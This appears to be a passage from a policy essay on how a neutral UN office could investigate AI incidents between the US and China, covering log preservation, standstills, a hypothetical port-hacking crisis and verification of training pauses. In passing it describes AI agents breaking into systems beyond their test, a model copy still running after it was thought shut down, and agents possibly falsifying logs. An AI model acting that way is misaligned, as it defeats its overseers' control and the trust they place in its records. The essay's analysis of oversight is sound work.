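The time limits are untested guesses. The request to keep logs has a good precedent in police work. Under the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, one member can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. The United States belongs to that convention, but China does not.

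The search for matching details copies what Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July. The victim would not have to open its networks. A ministry could cancel a stolen password and then share it with little risk, although sharing the names of its servers might reveal something about how the ministry works.

For a full investigation, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also suggests narrower early investigations that would give the public basic facts sooner. An office in a crisis should settle for a narrow investigation, because searching the training data would take too long and would be the hardest part to negotiate.

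Developers will object that this exposes trade secrets. OpenAI's arrangement with METR partly answers this objection. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, but the two sides agreed on how to describe each redaction, and Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of their report whether anything important was missing. OpenAI twice invited them back, the second time giving them a fuller set of transcripts after they had complained of gaps. An office should insist on the same right to state whether redactions have removed anything important.

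The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. A state facing a surprise inspection may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, as long as it tries to satisfy the inspectors some other way. No government has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work when a state is suspected of a violation.

Espionage is the harder objection. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. American security officials would feel much the same about a team with a Chinese member. The terms above are meant to avoid this problem by leaving the weights where they are. But an investigator who runs a model for two days would still learn something about its abilities, and the developer would have to accept that.

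The United States and China would also have to change their rules on sharing data. American law generally stops companies from giving the contents of customers' communications to outsiders. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval, and Beijing would surely want to approve transfers to a UN office too. Castro refused inspection in 1962 unless the inspectors also went to Florida, and Beijing would presumably insist that American developers accept the same terms as Chinese ones.

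### What an AI standstill could freeze

In 1962 Washington could see for itself whether Soviet ships were keeping their distance, although its information was sometimes late or wrong. An AI standstill would freeze some things that are much harder to see.

| What stops | Who stops it | What the rival can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet ships, 1962 | Moscow, by radio | Where the ships were, with delays |
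| Named AI agents | The operator | That attacks on its own networks have ended, but not whether copies are running elsewhere |
| Stolen credentials | The victim, once it knows which | Everything, because it cancels them itself |
| A training run | The developer | Perhaps a fall in electricity use, but not what the chips are computing |
| Open retaliation | The government considering it | Most of it |
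| Covert retaliation | The government considering it | Almost nothing until it happens |

Cancelling stolen credentials is the best first step, because the operator can send a list and the victim can cancel everything on it without either having to trust the other. Stopping named agents is more useful but takes more trust, because the operator may wrongly believe it has stopped them all. OpenAI found another copy of its research model running six days after it thought it had closed them all. If nobody yet knows who the operator is, the cloud company can cut off the servers the attack is coming from. It should copy them first, since switching off a server can destroy the evidence on it.

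Open retaliation is visible enough for a standstill to cover it. The recent understanding between Trump and Xi on keeping people involved in military decisions may help a little, because a standstill depends on somebody being able to hold back. Covert retaliation is a serious gap, because a government could publicly accept a standstill and use the time to break into the other side's power grid.

An AI standstill would fail, as Thant's first appeal did in Washington, if it asked the victim to hold back while the agents were still doing damage. The victim's restraint and the halt to the agents have to start together. The standstill should also expire, perhaps after 48 hours, so that accepting it is a small commitment and renewing it depends on new facts.

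### Seventy-two hours in a hypothetical port crisis

In an invented case, an American company is testing how well its AI agents break into software. At noon in Beijing, which is 11 pm in Washington, some of the agents get into a firm that supplies software to Chinese ports. Cranes stop in Shanghai and Ningbo, and nobody at the American company knows. Taiwan is in the news, and the Chinese military also uses these ports.

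| Hours | Direct line only | Office without access | Office with agreed access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–12 | Beijing traces the traffic to American servers and asks Washington | The Secretary-General learns of the dispute and rings both capitals | Beijing sends the desk a list of details, and developers stop deleting logs |
| 12–24 | Washington asks its companies, finds nothing and denies involvement | Both sides accept a 48-hour standstill, and a cloud company cuts off the servers | A developer finds a match and stops its agents, and a standstill begins |
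| 24–48 | Beijing sees more American traffic and stops taking calls | Developers refer the office's questions to their lawyers | The ports cancel stolen credentials, and investigators reach the developer |
| 48–72 | Beijing prepares to retaliate | The standstill runs out with no new facts | Investigators report what the agents were told to do |

If the two governments have only a direct line, the crisis goes wrong at about hour 20, when Washington denies involvement. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but a government can't warn its rival about an incident the company hasn't noticed. OpenAI took eight days to notice one in July. When more American traffic reaches the ports, Beijing has to conclude that Washington is lying or does not control its companies. It might then stop answering calls,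 as it has in earlier crises.

An office without access does better for about a day. It can propose a standstill that neither government wants to be seen asking for, and Beijing can check that the servers have been cut off. Beijing might also give the office evidence that it would never show Washington, but the office can only forward that evidence to companies that have no obligation to answer. When the standstill expires, the office has nothing to justify a renewal. It has probably also lost Beijing's trust if it passed on Washington's denial in the meantime.

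An office with agreed access could tell both governments on the first day whose agents were involved, before anyone issued a denial. Intent would be harder to establish. By hour 72, investigators could show that the agents started from an ordinary test and that the logs matched their hashes, but they could not rule out that somebody had trained the agents to behave this way or that the agents had falsified some log entries. Beijing might accept an accident as the most likely explanation and still demand compensation, which would be a good result.

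This design can fail in several other ways. Beijing might never send its list, because that would mean admitting how weak the ports' software was. The agents might belong to a developer that never signed up, or to someone using a downloaded model. Or the attack might be real, in which case Washington would block the search. Beijing would learn something from a refusal, but that would hardly calm the crisis.

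Even if every participating developer searches and finds no match, one of them may also still be responsible. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the agents belong to one of these developers, and that a developer finds its own agents 90% of the time when it has the details. If every developer reports no match, the chance that one of them is responsible is still 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.30), or about 19%. The office should therefore never announce that the companies have been ruled out.

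Much of the improvement comes from the access terms, which the two governments could write into their own channel. If Beijing sent its list directly to the US Treasury and the Treasury asked the developers about it that day, the false denial might never happen. The office adds something only if Beijing won't show its evidence to Washington, won't believe an American finding, or needs a company in a third country to answer. All three are quite likely in a suspected attack, but much less likely after an incident that Washington promptly admits.

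### When the harm is intended

An arms-race crisis is a harder test because there may be no accident to explain. Suppose Beijing believes that an American developer will finish training a superintelligent system within four months, and is preparing to sabotage the developer's data centres. The Secretary-General could still call both leaders, but no attack has taken place, so the desk has no stolen credentials to match and no agents to stop.

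A standstill here would require one side to pause its training run and the other to pause its sabotage, and neither could easily see whether the other was complying. Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, has suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and said he wished the United States and China would take it up (Yang, in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*). A neutral office could propose the thresholds, but to check that nobody had crossed them it would have to inspect training, which neither government is likely to allow.

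It is possible to work out roughly how good the checking would have to be. Take again a government that will sign a pause only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will comply. Suppose it starts out 60% sure, and that monitors never raise a false alarm but catch a hidden training run only some of the time, with probability d. After a clean report its confidence is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − d)),

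which reaches 75% when d is one half. If it starts out only 40% sure, the monitors would have to catch 78% of hidden runs. Inspectors from a third country might measure a data centre's electricity use from outside, but a developer could move the run or claim to be serving customers. Nobody knows what d would be.

Accurate findings could make a crisis worse. If inspectors reported that the American system was closer to completion than Beijing had thought, they would strengthen Beijing's case for sabotaging it. The mandate should therefore forbid the office from reporting on either side's progress unless both have agreed in advance what it may say.

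If the sabotage had already happened, the office would face much the same problem as ICAO did over flight 007 in 1983. A developer whose data centre had burned down might well let in investigators, who could probably tell whether the fire was deliberate but could not make Beijing open its records. The office could still ask both sides to preserve their evidence and suggest terms for a pause while the investigators worked. Beyond that, it would depend on the two governments wanting to stop.
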